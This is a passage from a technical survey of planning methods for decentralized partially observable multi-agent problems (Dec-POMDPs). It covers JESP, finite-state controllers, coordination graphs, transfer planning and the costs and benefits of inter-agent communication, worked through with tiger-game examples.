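The value function is also convex and piecewise linear in ξ. If we fix what the agents will do for the rest of the game, the expected reward is an average weighted by the entries of ξ, so it is linear in ξ. The best value is the maximum of a finite number of these linear functions. Value functions for POMDPs have the same shape, which lets Dibangoye and colleagues adapt methods from single-agent planning. Planning from one occupancy state then also gives a lower bound on the value of nearby ones.

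The difficulty now lies in choosing d. In the tiger game there are 81 joint decision rules after one sound and 6,561 after two, and the occupancy state gains entries just as quickly. To limit this growth, Dibangoye and colleagues' solver, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), groups similar histories. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value and stops when they are close enough, usually within 0.01. With this tolerance, it reached ten steps on the box-pushing, grid and Mars problems, where the exact solver of Koops and colleagues stopped earlier.

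### Improving one agent at a time

When finding an optimal plan is impractical, a planner can improve the agents' policies one at a time. Nair and colleagues proposed this method, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), in 2003. The planner gives every agent a starting policy, then picks one agent and finds its best response while holding the others' policies fixed. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent's policy can be improved on its own.

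Finding a best response is a single-agent problem because the partner's policy is known, so the planner can treat the partner's history as another hidden part of the environment. Each update never lowers the team's value, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process eventually stops. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's value by changing its policy alone.

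An equilibrium can be much worse than the best joint policy. In the three-step tiger game, suppose JESP starts with both agents always listening, which has a value of −6. The first agent's best response is to open a door at the third step if it heard the same side twice, which raises the value to −0.28. The second agent's best response is to do the same, and the team reaches the optimum of 5.19.

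Now suppose both agents start with a plan to open the left door at every step. The team loses 15 per step on average. If one agent listened instead, the average loss would be 46, and if it opened the other door, the loss would be 100. Listening would also provide no useful information, because the partner keeps restarting the game. Neither agent can improve the result alone, so JESP stops immediately with a value of −45, and the agents would have to change their plans together to do better.

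Planners can run JESP from many starting points and keep the best result, but this does not show how much better another joint policy might be. Szer and colleagues point out that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

### Keeping fewer trees

Memory-bounded dynamic programming, which Seuken and Zilberstein introduced in 2007, also works backwards from the last step, but at each step it keeps only a fixed number of policy trees per agent. To choose them, it first runs a simple policy forwards to find a belief that the team might have at that step. It keeps the pair of trees that works best for this belief, then repeats the process with other beliefs until it has enough pairs.

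If the algorithm keeps three trees per agent in the tiger game, it builds only 27 new trees per agent at each step, however long the game is, so the total work grows in proportion to the horizon. The number of observations is still a problem, because every new tree needs a smaller tree for each possible observation. With four actions and five observations, as in box pushing, three old trees per agent lead to 4 × 3⁵ = 972 new ones per agent, and about 945,000 pairs. Later versions save time by concentrating on the most likely observations.

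The planner can calculate the value of the resulting joint policy, which gives a lower bound on the best value. But it may have discarded a tree that is part of the best joint policy, and the method gives no upper bound on the best value, so it can't show how much value was lost.

### Policies with a fixed number of memory states

A finite-state controller limits what an agent remembers while it acts. It has a fixed set of memory states, or nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next observation determines which node the agent moves to. The controller below carries out the three-step tiger plan and then starts again.

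| Node | Action | Next node after hearing left | Next node after hearing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | listen | Left once | Right once |
| Left once | listen | Left twice | Mixed |
| Right once | listen | Mixed | Right twice |
| Left twice | open right | Start | Start |
| Right twice | open left | Start | Start |
| Mixed | listen | Start | Start |

Two agents with this controller earn 5.19 every three steps for as long as they play. They stay synchronized without communicating because both return to the starting node every three steps, regardless of what they hear. The controller has six nodes, while a full policy for 100 steps would list an action for each of about 10³⁰ observation sequences.

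A pair of controllers is easy to evaluate because what happens next depends only on the state and the two current nodes, so the planner here has to track only 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 combinations. Finding good controllers is harder. Methods that adjust all the actions and transitions together tend to get stuck at local optima, and a controller with too few nodes may be unable to represent a good policy. If later rewards are discounted, a large enough controller can come as close to the best value as desired, but it may be too large to be practical.

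Controllers also make JESP practical on much larger problems, because the planner only has to include the partner's current node in the hidden state, not the partner's entire history. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to problems where only the starting state is random. Once the partner's controller is fixed, the agent's problem is also deterministic. Each observation can then only rule out possible starting states, which makes the best response much easier to compute.

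In the largest test by You and colleagues, two agents cross a 5 × 5 grid in which 14 of the connections may be blocked. An agent can see a blockage only from next to it, but it can also see where its partner goes and infer something from that. The problem has more than 10 million states and about 1,800 observations per agent. Their method took 28 minutes and found policies with an average return of 873, while an earlier version of JESP took 69 minutes and reached 531. On the smallest grid, 3 × 3, multi-agent A∗ ran out of memory at ten steps.

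The method does not apply if actions or observations are unreliable, as they are in the tiger game. It guarantees only an equilibrium, and the tests provide no upper bound on the best return, so a return of 873, though much better than 531, might still be far from the optimum.

### The 2026 method for small memories

In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) give each agent a few memory states and a rule for using them that can change from step to step. At each step, the agent uses its latest observation and current memory state to choose an action and a new memory state.

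The algorithm starts with random policies. It calculates the probability of each combination of state, observations and memory states at every step. It then works backwards through the game, looking at each step for a better rule for each agent while holding everything else fixed. The computation per pass grows polynomially with the number of combinations of states, actions, observations and memory states, but that number grows quickly as agents are added.

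To avoid poor local optima, the algorithm changes each rule only part of the way towards the one that currently looks best. This keeps some randomness in the policies, so the team continues to reach situations it would otherwise stop exploring. The algorithm also gives extra weight to high rewards at first. Sinha and colleagues explain this weighting with a one-step game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ.

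Suppose each agent initially chooses A with probability 0.9. Against such a partner, A has an expected reward of 0.8 and B has −8.4, so ordinary best responses lead both agents to A. The risk-seeking version replaces the expected value of a reward X with

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λX)],

where a larger λ gives more weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, A scores 1.9 and B scores 3.7, because the 10% chance of earning 6 now outweighs the likely loss. Both agents switch to B. The algorithm then gradually reduces λ to 0, which brings back the ordinary expected reward, and continues until the policies settle.

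For a fixed λ, no update lowers the objective, and the process converges to a point where no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single step. This is a weaker guarantee than JESP's. In the tiger game, always listening is one such point, because remembering the first sound helps only if a later rule uses it, and changing a single step can't add both the memory and its use. JESP can change both rules at once and escape, as it did in the three-step game. When Sinha and colleagues removed the gradual updates, their algorithm reached exactly the value of always listening, −200 at horizon 100.

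With both features and two memory states per agent, it did much better, but still reached only 120.3. Four states raised this to 152.0. Yet two states are enough to carry out the three-step plan, since an agent only has to remember one earlier sound. Repeating that plan 33 times and listening once at the end is worth 169.3. The shortfall therefore comes from the search getting stuck, not from the memory limit.

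The method compares better on larger problems. On the Mars problem with 100 steps, it found a joint policy with a value of 253.9 using three memory states, compared with 249.9 for FB-HSVI. Sinha and colleagues tuned the settings for each problem and reported the best of five starts, so a single run may do worse.

### How far from optimal are the long plans?

A planner that cannot find the best joint policy may still be able to show that the one it found is nearly as good. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, use one search to find good policies and another to find upper bounds on the value of the best policy.

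The search for policies lets each agent remember only its last few observations, usually up to three, and limits how many partial policies it extends at each step. This gives up the guarantee of optimality, since the discarded policies may include the best one. Upper bounds come from assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps, which splits a long game into short ones that the solver can handle. For 100 steps of box pushing, this gives a bound of 2,453.4, compared with 2,628.1 if the agents could always see the state.

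The table lists the best values reported in the papers discussed here, along with the lowest upper bounds. GA-FSC is a genetic algorithm from 2013 that evolves finite-state controllers.

| Problem | Horizon | Best policy found | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall | Method that found the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% | Koops and colleagues (2024) |
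| Mars rovers | 100 | 253.9 | 265.7 | 4.4% | Sinha and colleagues |
| Meeting on a grid | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% | GA-FSC |
| Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% | Koops and colleagues (2024) |

The box-pushing result is strong, and three searches taking nine seconds in total came close to it, finding a joint policy worth 2,431.4. In the other problems, the gap could mean that better policies exist or that the bound is too high.

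At least some of the published policies for the tiger game can be improved. A team can play the best three-step plan five times and then the best five-step plan, starting each one afresh, because the planner has no reason to favor either door when a new plan starts. Based on the exact results, this scores 5 × 5.19 + 7.03 ≈ 33.0 over 20 steps, compared with 29.1 for the best policy found by either FB-HSVI or Koops and colleagues' 2024 search. Over 50 steps, the same approach scores 84.9 instead of 81.0. Koops and colleagues knew that better 50-step policies existed, but finding them would have required a memory of four observations, which made the search too large.

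Some of the near-optimality claims also need checking. In 2023, Koops and colleagues credited FB-HSVI with a ten-step box-pushing policy within 0.01 of the best value. Sinha and colleagues list that policy at 223.74 and one from the 2024 search at 224.28. The near-optimality claim and the higher value cannot both be right if the two groups solved the same version of the problem. Koops and colleagues checked their 2024 values with separate code, but could not find an implementation of FB-HSVI to run.

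The number of states is a poor guide to how hard these problems are. Sinha and colleagues found that agents with no memory beyond their latest observation could earn a reward of 2,228.6 in 100 steps of box pushing, about 91% of the upper bound. In the tiger game, which has only two states, the same kind of agents lost 123. Box pushing has far more possible policies, but an agent can usually see what it needs to do next. In the tiger game, a single sound is never enough to justify opening a door, so the planner has to coordinate what both agents remember as well as what they do.

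## What structure lets planning scale to many agents?

Most standard test problems for team planners have two agents. Twenty agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions at a single step, even before accounting for what each agent has observed so far. Planning for large teams is practical only if the agents affect each other in limited ways, so researchers have looked for restrictions that rule out the hardest cases but still fit some real problems.

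### Easier classes of team problems

Goldman and Zilberstein worked out how three restrictions change the difficulty of planning. In their main example, two robots on a grid want to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own location but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail.

A problem has independent transitions if the state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes in a way that depends only on itself and that agent's own action. For two agents, this means

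P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

The robots satisfy this condition as long as they only move around. If they can also push obstacles, they may push the same one from opposite sides, and then each robot's next position depends on what the other does.

A problem has independent observations if each agent's observations depend only on its own part of the state and its own action. Giving the robots flashlights would break this condition, because one robot's light could change what the other sees.

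In a goal-oriented problem, every action carries a penalty, and the team earns a reward only if it is in a goal state when time runs out.

The table shows what these restrictions achieve in Dec-MDPs, where the agents' combined observations reveal the state.

| Restrictions | What a local policy depends on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| none | the whole local history | NEXP-complete |
| goal-oriented | the whole local history | NEXP-complete |
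| independent transitions and observations | the agent's own current state and the time | NP-complete |
| both kinds of independence, one goal, equal action costs | the agent's own current state and the time | P-complete |
| both kinds of independence, several goals, equal action costs, and switching goals never pays | the agent's own current state and the time | P-complete |

The two kinds of independence help so much because they make memory unnecessary. Each agent knows its own part of the state exactly, and its past observations give it no information about its partner. On a 3 × 3 grid with ten steps, a local policy then needs at most 90 entries, one for each location and time, while a policy based on full histories could need about 436 million.

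A computer can evaluate a pair of such small policies quickly, which puts the problem in NP. Finding the best pair is still hard, because the shared reward makes each agent's best choice depend on the other's. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that finding the best pair is hard even when two agents each decide only once.

Agents with a single goal and equal costs don't need to coordinate. Two Mars rovers that have to return to the same lander, for example, can each plan their own quickest route. Planning is harder with several possible meeting points, because a rover may drift off course and end up closer to a different one, with no way to tell its partner. If switching meeting points is never worthwhile, the planner can solve the problem for each one separately and choose the best.

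In 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the independence conditions make planning easier when even the agents' combined observations do not reveal the state. They also excluded environmental signals that both agents can see, such as the weather. Two robots could use the weather to coordinate without messages by agreeing to meet at one place if it is sunny and another if it is not.

### Coordination graphs

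In many problems, the agents aren't fully independent, but each interacts directly with only a few others. A factored model captures this by describing the state as a list of variables and the reward as a sum of terms that each involve few variables and agents. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr use such models to draw a coordination graph, which has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions affect the same term.

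Consider 20 traffic lights along a road, each with a short, medium or long green phase. How well traffic flows between two neighbouring lights depends on both of their settings. The coordination graph is a chain, and the total value is

Q(a) = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₃) + … + Q₁₉(a₁₉, a₂₀).

Each of the 19 terms is a table with nine entries, so 171 numbers describe the value of all 3.5 billion joint actions. Suppose the table for the first two lights is as follows.

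| | Light 2 short | Light 2 medium | Light 2 long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light 1 short | **4** | 0 | 1 |
| Light 1 medium | 2 | **5** | 0 |
| Light 1 long | 0 | 3 | **2** |

Light 1 appears in no other table, so its best setting depends only on light 2. Variable elimination uses this to find the best joint action:

1. For each setting of light 2, record light 1's best reply and its score. Here the scores are 4, 5 and 2.
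2. Add these scores to the table for lights 2 and 3. For each setting of light 3, record the best setting of light 2 and the combined score.
3. Continue along the road until only light 20 remains, and choose its setting with the highest score.
4. Go back along the road, looking up each light's recorded reply to the setting just chosen.

Each of the 19 eliminations compares nine combinations, for a total of 171. The procedure finds the exact best joint action because it discards a light's setting only when another does at least as well with the next light's setting held fixed.

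If the road is a ring, light 1 also interacts with light 20. The planner then has to record light 1's best reply to each of the nine combinations of lights 2 and 20, which takes 27 comparisons. Light 20 stays in every later table until the end, so the total is 18 × 27 + 9 = 495. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) gives a running time that grows in proportion to

n · |A|^k,

where n is the number of agents and k is the largest number of agents that the planner has to consider together in one elimination. On a chain k is 2, and on a ring it is 3. The related quantity in graph theory is called the induced width. Adding agents is cheap if k stays the same, but each increase in k multiplies the work by the number of actions.

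The order of elimination also matters. If 19 lights surround a central one and interact only with it, the planner can eliminate the outer lights first and compare nine combinations each time. Starting with the central light would require a table of about 1.2 billion entries, each giving its best reply to one combination of the other lights' settings. *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015) notes that finding the best order is NP-complete, although rules of thumb often work well.

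Some graphs are too wide whatever order is used. On a 20 × 20 grid of lights, even the best order produces a table covering at least 20 lights, which again has at least 3.5 billion entries. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011, first published in 2003) says that the width may be prohibitive in some practical problems.

Guestrin and colleagues also used factoring for decisions with long-term effects. They approximated the long-term value as a weighted sum of functions that each involve only a few variables. In their main test, each agent decides whether to reboot one computer in a network. A dead computer makes its neighbours more likely to fail, but rebooting loses the job in progress. With 30 computers, there are more than 10²⁸ states and about a billion joint actions. For a given network shape, planning time grew only linearly with the number of computers, and the agents'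 estimated performance was close to an upper bound. On one network, a ring made of smaller rings, the graph was too wide for their more detailed value functions.

These agents can see the variables that matter to their own terms, and in general they exchange messages before each action. This removes the main difficulty of a Dec-POMDP.

### Graphs over whole policies

Without messages, a planner has to choose a complete local policy for each agent in advance. It can still use a coordination graph if the value of a joint policy splits into terms

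V(π) = V₁(π₁, π₂) + V₂(π₂, π₃) + …

that each depend on only a few agents' policies. Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced network-distributed POMDPs in 2005 for problems where this holds. The reward is a sum of local terms, and no agent can affect another agent's local state or observations.

Sensor networks are the usual example. Each sensor chooses where to look, and two neighbouring sensors must look at the same place to locate a target. Looking somewhere doesn't move the target or change what another sensor sees. If sensor 3 shares targets only with sensors 2 and 4, the planner can find sensor 3's best response from the policies of those two sensors, however large the network is.

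The tables are now much larger because each entry is for a pair of policies instead of a pair of actions. If each agent has as many actions and observations as in the tiger game, one table has about 4.8 million entries for three steps and 2 × 10¹⁴ for four. A chain of agents therefore removes the exponential growth with the number of agents, but the growth with the horizon remains.

According to Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, planners for network-distributed POMDPs had reached 15 agents. They point out that the independence conditions these models require exclude many interesting tasks, such as two robots carrying a chair. When one robot moves its end, it changes the other's situation.

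### Why local rewards don't stay local

When agents can affect each other's situations, a reward that involves only neighbours at one step can depend on distant agents over several steps. Oliehoek and colleagues illustrate this with six houses in a row and five firefighters. Firefighter 1 can work at house 1 or 2, firefighter 2 at house 2 or 3, and so on. Fire can spread between neighbouring houses, and the team loses reward for each burning house.

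With one step left, what happens at house 3 depends on the fires at houses 2, 3 and 4, and on firefighters 2 and 3. With two steps left, firefighters 1 and 4 matter too, because they can put out the fires at houses 2 and 4 before they spread to house 3. The table shows which firefighters the planner has to consider together.

| Steps left | Groups of firefighters in the value function |
|---|---|
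| 1 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 |
| 2 | 1–4, 2–5 |
| 3 | 1–5 |

In a longer row, each additional step adds one firefighter to each side of a group, so a six-step value involves groups of 12. Although the graph of immediate rewards is a chain, the graph needed for exact values quickly becomes wide.

Upper bounds that assume the agents can see the state have the same problem. Oliehoek and colleagues note that these bounds become fully coupled after just one step backwards. The best joint action then depends on every house, so the value no longer splits into local terms.

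### Transfer planning

Oliehoek and colleagues keep the small groups anyway and accept an approximation. Distant agents often have less influence than close ones, so ignoring them may do little harm. Their method estimates future rewards for each pair of neighbouring firefighters by solving a separate problem with only two firefighters and three houses, and it uses the same solution for every pair along the row. They named the method transfer planning after transfer learning, in which a program starts one task with what it learned on another.

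The planner then works forwards from the first step. At each step, it uses the estimates from the small problem to choose a rule for every agent that maps that agent's history to an action. It never revises earlier rules. To save time, it treats some related events as independent when calculating probabilities, and replaces variable elimination with an approximate method in which neighbouring parts of the graph repeatedly exchange scores.

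The method has no guarantee, but it did well on problems small enough to check. With two or three firefighters, it matched the best possible value in every case where that value was known, provided the two-firefighter problem was solved with a tight enough bound. It also matched the known best values in a problem where three or four islands must send radio messages without interfering with each other.

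The largest tests used the firefighting problem with up to 1,000 agents, but only for two or three steps. Longer horizons reduced that number to 750 for four steps, 300 for five and 100 for six. Planning time grew linearly with the number of agents, and the computer ran out of memory before time became the limit. Earlier methods for general factored Dec-POMDPs had reached 20 agents.

At this scale, the policies were compared only with agents that acted at random, which is a weak baseline, especially for short horizons. In the small firefighting problems, a team whose members each repeated one well-chosen action did fairly well over a few steps, but finding the best such team took too much computation with hundreds of agents. Oliehoek and colleagues expected their large-scale policies to be close to optimal because adding a sixth step hardly changed the total reward, which implies that almost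 all the fires were already out. This is good evidence that the policies work, but a better policy might put the fires out sooner.

The radio problem shows how much the results depend on short histories. Each agent can receive three possible observations at each step, so it has 27 possible histories after three steps. Agents interact in groups of three, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations of histories per group. The planner ran out of memory at longer horizons.

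### Summarising the rest of the team by its influence

Influence-based abstraction accounts for the effects of distant agents without planning for all of them at once. Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee developed it for Dec-POMDPs in 2010. An agent needs to know only how another agent's policy affects the variables in its own part of the problem, not the whole policy.

Suppose one rover has to prepare a site before a second rover can take a sample there, and nothing the second rover does affects the first. Over ten steps, the second rover's planning problem depends on the first rover's policy only through ten numbers, the probabilities that the site is ready at each step. The first rover may have millions of policies, but many produce the same ten numbers. For each set of numbers, the planner can keep the policy that does best on the first rover's other tasks and discard the rest.

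This loses nothing, but the summary is not always short. In the row of houses, the fire at house 3 affects house 2, but it also depends on what happened at house 2 earlier. To plan exactly for the firefighter at the end of the row, we would need the probability of a fire at house 3 after every relevant history of house 2, and the number of these histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

Influences can also provide upper bounds on the value a large team can achieve. If we divide a problem into small parts and assume that each receives the most favourable outside influence, the sum of their best values is at least the best value for the whole team. A planner could use this bound to judge policies from methods like transfer planning, though it will be loose if the parts affect each other strongly.

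### Deterministic dynamics

Two more recent approaches exploit other kinds of structure. The first, a version of JESP by You and colleagues, handles problems where only the starting state is random. This restriction simplifies each agent's best response but doesn't remove the main obstacle to larger teams. The number of joint histories can still grow exponentially, because different starting states produce different observation sequences. The method avoids listing these histories only because it looks for an equilibrium, which may not be the best joint plan.

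Their tests increased the number of states and observations but always used two agents. In their navigation problem with 10 million states, the two agents' positions on the 25 grid points account for a factor of 625, and a third agent would multiply the total by another 25. Computing a best response also requires tracking every partner's memory states, which adds another factor per partner.

Within these limits, the method reached an average return of 316 on a problem where two robots deliver four boxes on a 5 × 5 grid. An earlier planner that works the same way but does not exploit determinism reached 237 and took about twice as long. On the smallest problems, an older version that computes each best response more exactly did slightly better, but it could not handle the larger ones.

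### Counting policies

The second approach is for teams with many interchangeable agents. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, assume the agents fall into a few groups. All members of a group have the same actions and observations, and swapping what two of them do or observe does not change any probability or reward. The value of a joint policy then depends only on how many agents in each group follow each local policy.

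For example, suppose a single group has 12 agents, each with two actions and two possible observations. Over two steps, each agent has eight policies, so there are 8¹² joint policies, or about 69 billion. But the planner only needs to consider how many agents follow each policy, which leaves 50,388 possibilities.

A related 2022 method by Tanya Braun and colleagues counted actions and observations instead, giving the group a policy that reacts to how many members made each observation. This shrinks the model but enlarges the set of policies. In this example, there are 13 possible counts to react to and 13 ways to divide the group between the two actions, so there would be 13¹⁴ two-step policies, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, far more than the 69 billion joint policies the method was meant to simplify.

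Karabulut and Braun prove that, with their method, planning time grows polynomially with the number of agents if the number of groups, actions, observations and steps stays fixed. But the polynomial's degree depends on the number of local policies, which grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. A three-step tiger game with 12 agents, three actions and two sounds has about 10⁴⁰ joint policies. Counting only how many agents follow each local policy, rather than which ones, reduces this to about 3 × 10³¹.

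The paper contains no experiments, and it notes that counting helps only when there are many agents relative to the number of policies. Policy counting also suits different problems than coordination graphs do. In the row of houses, each firefighter can reach different houses, so no two firefighters are interchangeable. Policy counting can handle teams in which everyone affects everyone else, as long as only the totals matter.

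### When the graph leaves out a real link

Most of these methods take the structure of the problem as given. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014), for instance, follows earlier work in assuming that a designer can easily identify a suitable factoring, though it notes that agents might also learn one. If the designer overlooks a link, variable elimination will still find the exact optimum, but for a model that omits that link.

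Suppose the lights at the two ends of the road feed the same motorway junction, and nobody included this in the model. Each end light adds 3 to the team's reward with a long green phase and 2 with a short one, whatever the other lights do. If both end lights use long phases, the junction jams and the team loses 10.

| End lights | Value in the model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| both long | **6** | −4 |
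| one long, one short | 5 | **5** |
| both short | 4 | 4 |

The planner chooses the worst option and predicts that it has the highest value. More searching would not help, since the planner has already found the best option under its model.

For a single decision, the loss from leaving out a term is at most the difference between that term's highest and lowest values. Here the limit is 10 and the actual loss is 9. So it is safe to omit a link if its effect is small for every combination of actions. This is consistent with experiments by Oliehoek and colleagues, which compared the small groups with larger ones that included more of the true links. With three and five firefighters, the results were often the same, though the larger groups sometimes did slightly better or slightly worse.

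A bad graph can also be worse than none. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) asked small language models which agents in a simulated team should coordinate, and used the answers as graphs for a learning method. With graphs from the weakest model, the team's average score was −19.0 when pushing a heavy object and −45.1 when two agents had to tell each other where to go, compared with −12.8 and −29.9 for the same method without a graph. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing links from that of links with the wrong strength.

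Over several steps, a missing link can also lead agents to misread their observations. In the tiger game, an agent whose model leaves out the restart would assign probability 0.97 to the tiger's location after hearing two matching sounds, even if its partner opened a door at the second step and the true probability is 0.5.

Simulating the whole team can reveal some of these errors. Oliehoek and colleagues ran each joint policy 10,000 times in the full model, so their results include the effects of links that the planner had ignored to save time. But a simulation cannot reveal a link that the full model also lacks. If two agents share a power supply or network connection that nobody thought to include, the predicted and simulated values can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

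## What does communication buy, and what does it cost?

In the two-step tiger game, agents can raise their best achievable value from −4 to about 10.8 by telling each other what they heard. The higher figure assumes that messages carry no penalty, arrive at once and contain everything the agents know. Real channels rarely meet all three conditions, so how much a team gains depends on the penalty for sending a message, the delay, and what the agents can work out from silence or from each other's actions.

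### When everyone shares everything

Suppose every agent sends its latest action and observation to all the others after each step, and the messages always arrive before the next decision. All the agents then have the same joint history, so each of them can calculate the same joint belief b. After joint action a and joint observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

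This is the same update that a single agent would make if it took the joint actions and received the joint observations. A planner can solve the POMDP for that agent and give everyone the resulting policy. At each step, every agent looks up the joint action for the current belief and carries out its own part. No plan can do better, because no agent has more information than the joint history.

The agents all need the same policy, even if each already has an optimal one. If two joint actions are equally good and the agents break the tie differently, they may take a joint action much worse than either. Garrido-Merchán points out that converting a team problem to a single-agent one preserves the best value but loses track of which of the best joint actions each agent will pick.

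Sharing all information among agents lowers the complexity of planning from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, which is still hard (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026, *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*).

### Why a price brings the difficulty back

Goldman and Zilberstein add a set of messages to the model, with a penalty for each message and none for silence. They study exchanges that reveal the full state to both agents. If these exchanges carry no penalty, planning is P-complete. Yet they conclude that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they consider. Planning is still NEXP-complete for general Dec-MDPs and NP-complete for those with independent transitions and observations.

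The two results are compatible because the second covers every possible penalty for sending messages, and free communication is an easy special case. In some problems in each class, sending a message loses more reward than it could ever gain. Under the best plan for such a problem, the agents never send messages, so the planner has to solve the original problem without communication.

Adding messages doesn't make planning harder, at least when they consist of observations and all carry the same penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein show this by adding one bit to the state to mark whether it is time to talk or to act, which removes the need for a separate channel.

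They also prove that if every message costs the same and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, agents need no messages other than their latest observations. This can fail when costs differ. For example, a robot might do better to send one coordinate of its position if that costs less than sending both.

### When is a message worth sending?

A message is worth sending if, once every agent adjusts to it, the team's expected reward rises by more than the penalty for sending it. Suppose both agents in the two-step tiger game listen first, and then agent 1 tells agent 2 what it heard but agent 2 doesn't reply.

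Agent 2 now knows both sounds, but agent 1 still knows only its own and will open the door opposite that sound. If the sounds differ, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. Agent 2 then gets −15 on average for opening the same door as agent 1, −46 for listening and −100 for opening the other door, so it should still follow agent 1. The second step is therefore worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, and the total is 7.5. The message is worth 11.5, and agent 2 uses it more to match agent 1's choice than to locate the tiger.

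A reply would add nothing if the two agents heard the same side, because neither would change its action. If they heard different sides, a reply would let both listen again, which scores −2 instead of −15. The reply therefore improves the score by 13 in about a quarter of cases, or 3.3 on average. Agent 2 can send fewer messages by replying only when it heard a different side. Agent 1 can then take silence to mean that both heard the same side.

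Agent 1 can also send the first message less often, by sending it only when it heard the tiger on the left. Its silence then means it heard the tiger on the right. The table compares these options, and the last column shows the total after subtracting 5 for each message.

| What the agents send | Average number of messages | Value before paying | Value at a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | −4 | −4 |
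| agent 1 reports | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| both report | 2 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| agent 1 reports, agent 2 replies if it disagrees | 1.255 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| agent 1 reports only "left" | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| agent 1 reports only "left", agent 2 replies if it disagrees | 0.755 | 10.8 | **7.0** |

The last option is the best of the six up to a price of 13. Between 13 and 23 the agents should drop the reply, and above 23 all of these messages cost more than they bring in.

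Silence is only informative if the channel is reliable. If the channel loses a reply from agent 2, agent 1 takes the silence for agreement and opens a door while agent 2 listens. This scores −46 on average, much worse than if agent 2 had followed. Even if replies carry no penalty, the agents should stop using them once the channel loses more than about 30%.

### The imaginary coordinator

Most teams share some of their information but not all of it. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) plan for these cases by splitting what each agent knows into common information and private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the coordinator doesn't know what each agent has seen privately, it gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that specifies an action for every piece of private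 information the agent might have.

In the smallest example, two agents each decide once. Both see a shared signal, each also sees a private one, and every signal and action has two possible values. A policy has to cover four combinations of signals, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can treat each value of the shared signal separately. For each value, an agent has four possible rules and the pair has 16, so there are only 32 cases to check.

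For longer problems, let c be the common information and p everyone's private information. The coordinator keeps a belief over both the state and p,

π(s, p) = P(s, p | c),

and uses it to choose rules γ₁, …, γₙ. Agent i then takes the action γᵢ(pᵢ). Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the real state plus all private information, its actions are the sets of rules, and its observations are whatever the agents newly share.

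No agent has to act as the coordinator, because every agent has the common information and can work out what the coordinator would decide, then apply its own rule. The approach also loses no generality. Any local policy maps common and private information to an action, so fixing the common information leaves a rule that maps private information to an action, which is the kind of rule the coordinator issues.

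In the second step of the tiger game, the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of rules if the agents share nothing. If both agents report the sounds they heard, it chooses among nine joint actions for each combination of sounds. If only agent 1 reports, the coordinator chooses an action for agent 1 and a rule for agent 2, which leaves 27 pairs for each of the two possible reports.

If the agents never share information, the coordinator learns nothing during the game, and its belief is the occupancy state that Dibangoye and colleagues use. The rules reduce to plain actions when the agents share everything, and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Mahajan and Mannan note that researchers had already used versions of this idea for particular sharing patterns, such as periodic sharing.

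### Sharing late

The coordinator's method is most useful when private information stays small. If agents in the tiger game share everything one step late, each has only one private sound at a time, and the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of rules at every step. A longer delay means more pairs, but the number doesn't keep growing as the game goes on, as it does without sharing.

Late information can also be useful in itself, though not always.

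| Tiger game | No sharing | One step late | At once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −4 | −4 | 10.8 |
| 3 steps | 5.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

The shared sounds come too late to help in the two-step game, but in the three-step game the agents can compare their first sounds before the last decision.

A short delay does not solve the planning problem on its own, because the common history keeps growing. Liu and Zhang prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) that if agents remember everything, the number of combinations of common and private information grows exponentially with time, no matter how the agents divide information between the two. They therefore plan with a shortened version of the common history, such as its most recent part.

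One main condition for this to work is that the belief π depends only on the common information, not on which policies the agents followed earlier. Otherwise the planner would have to consider every possible past policy when working backwards from the last step. One-step-late sharing meets this condition because the agents also share their past actions.

The second condition is that observations must be informative enough to make old ones dispensable. Formally, there must be some γ > 0 such that for any two beliefs b and b′,

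‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

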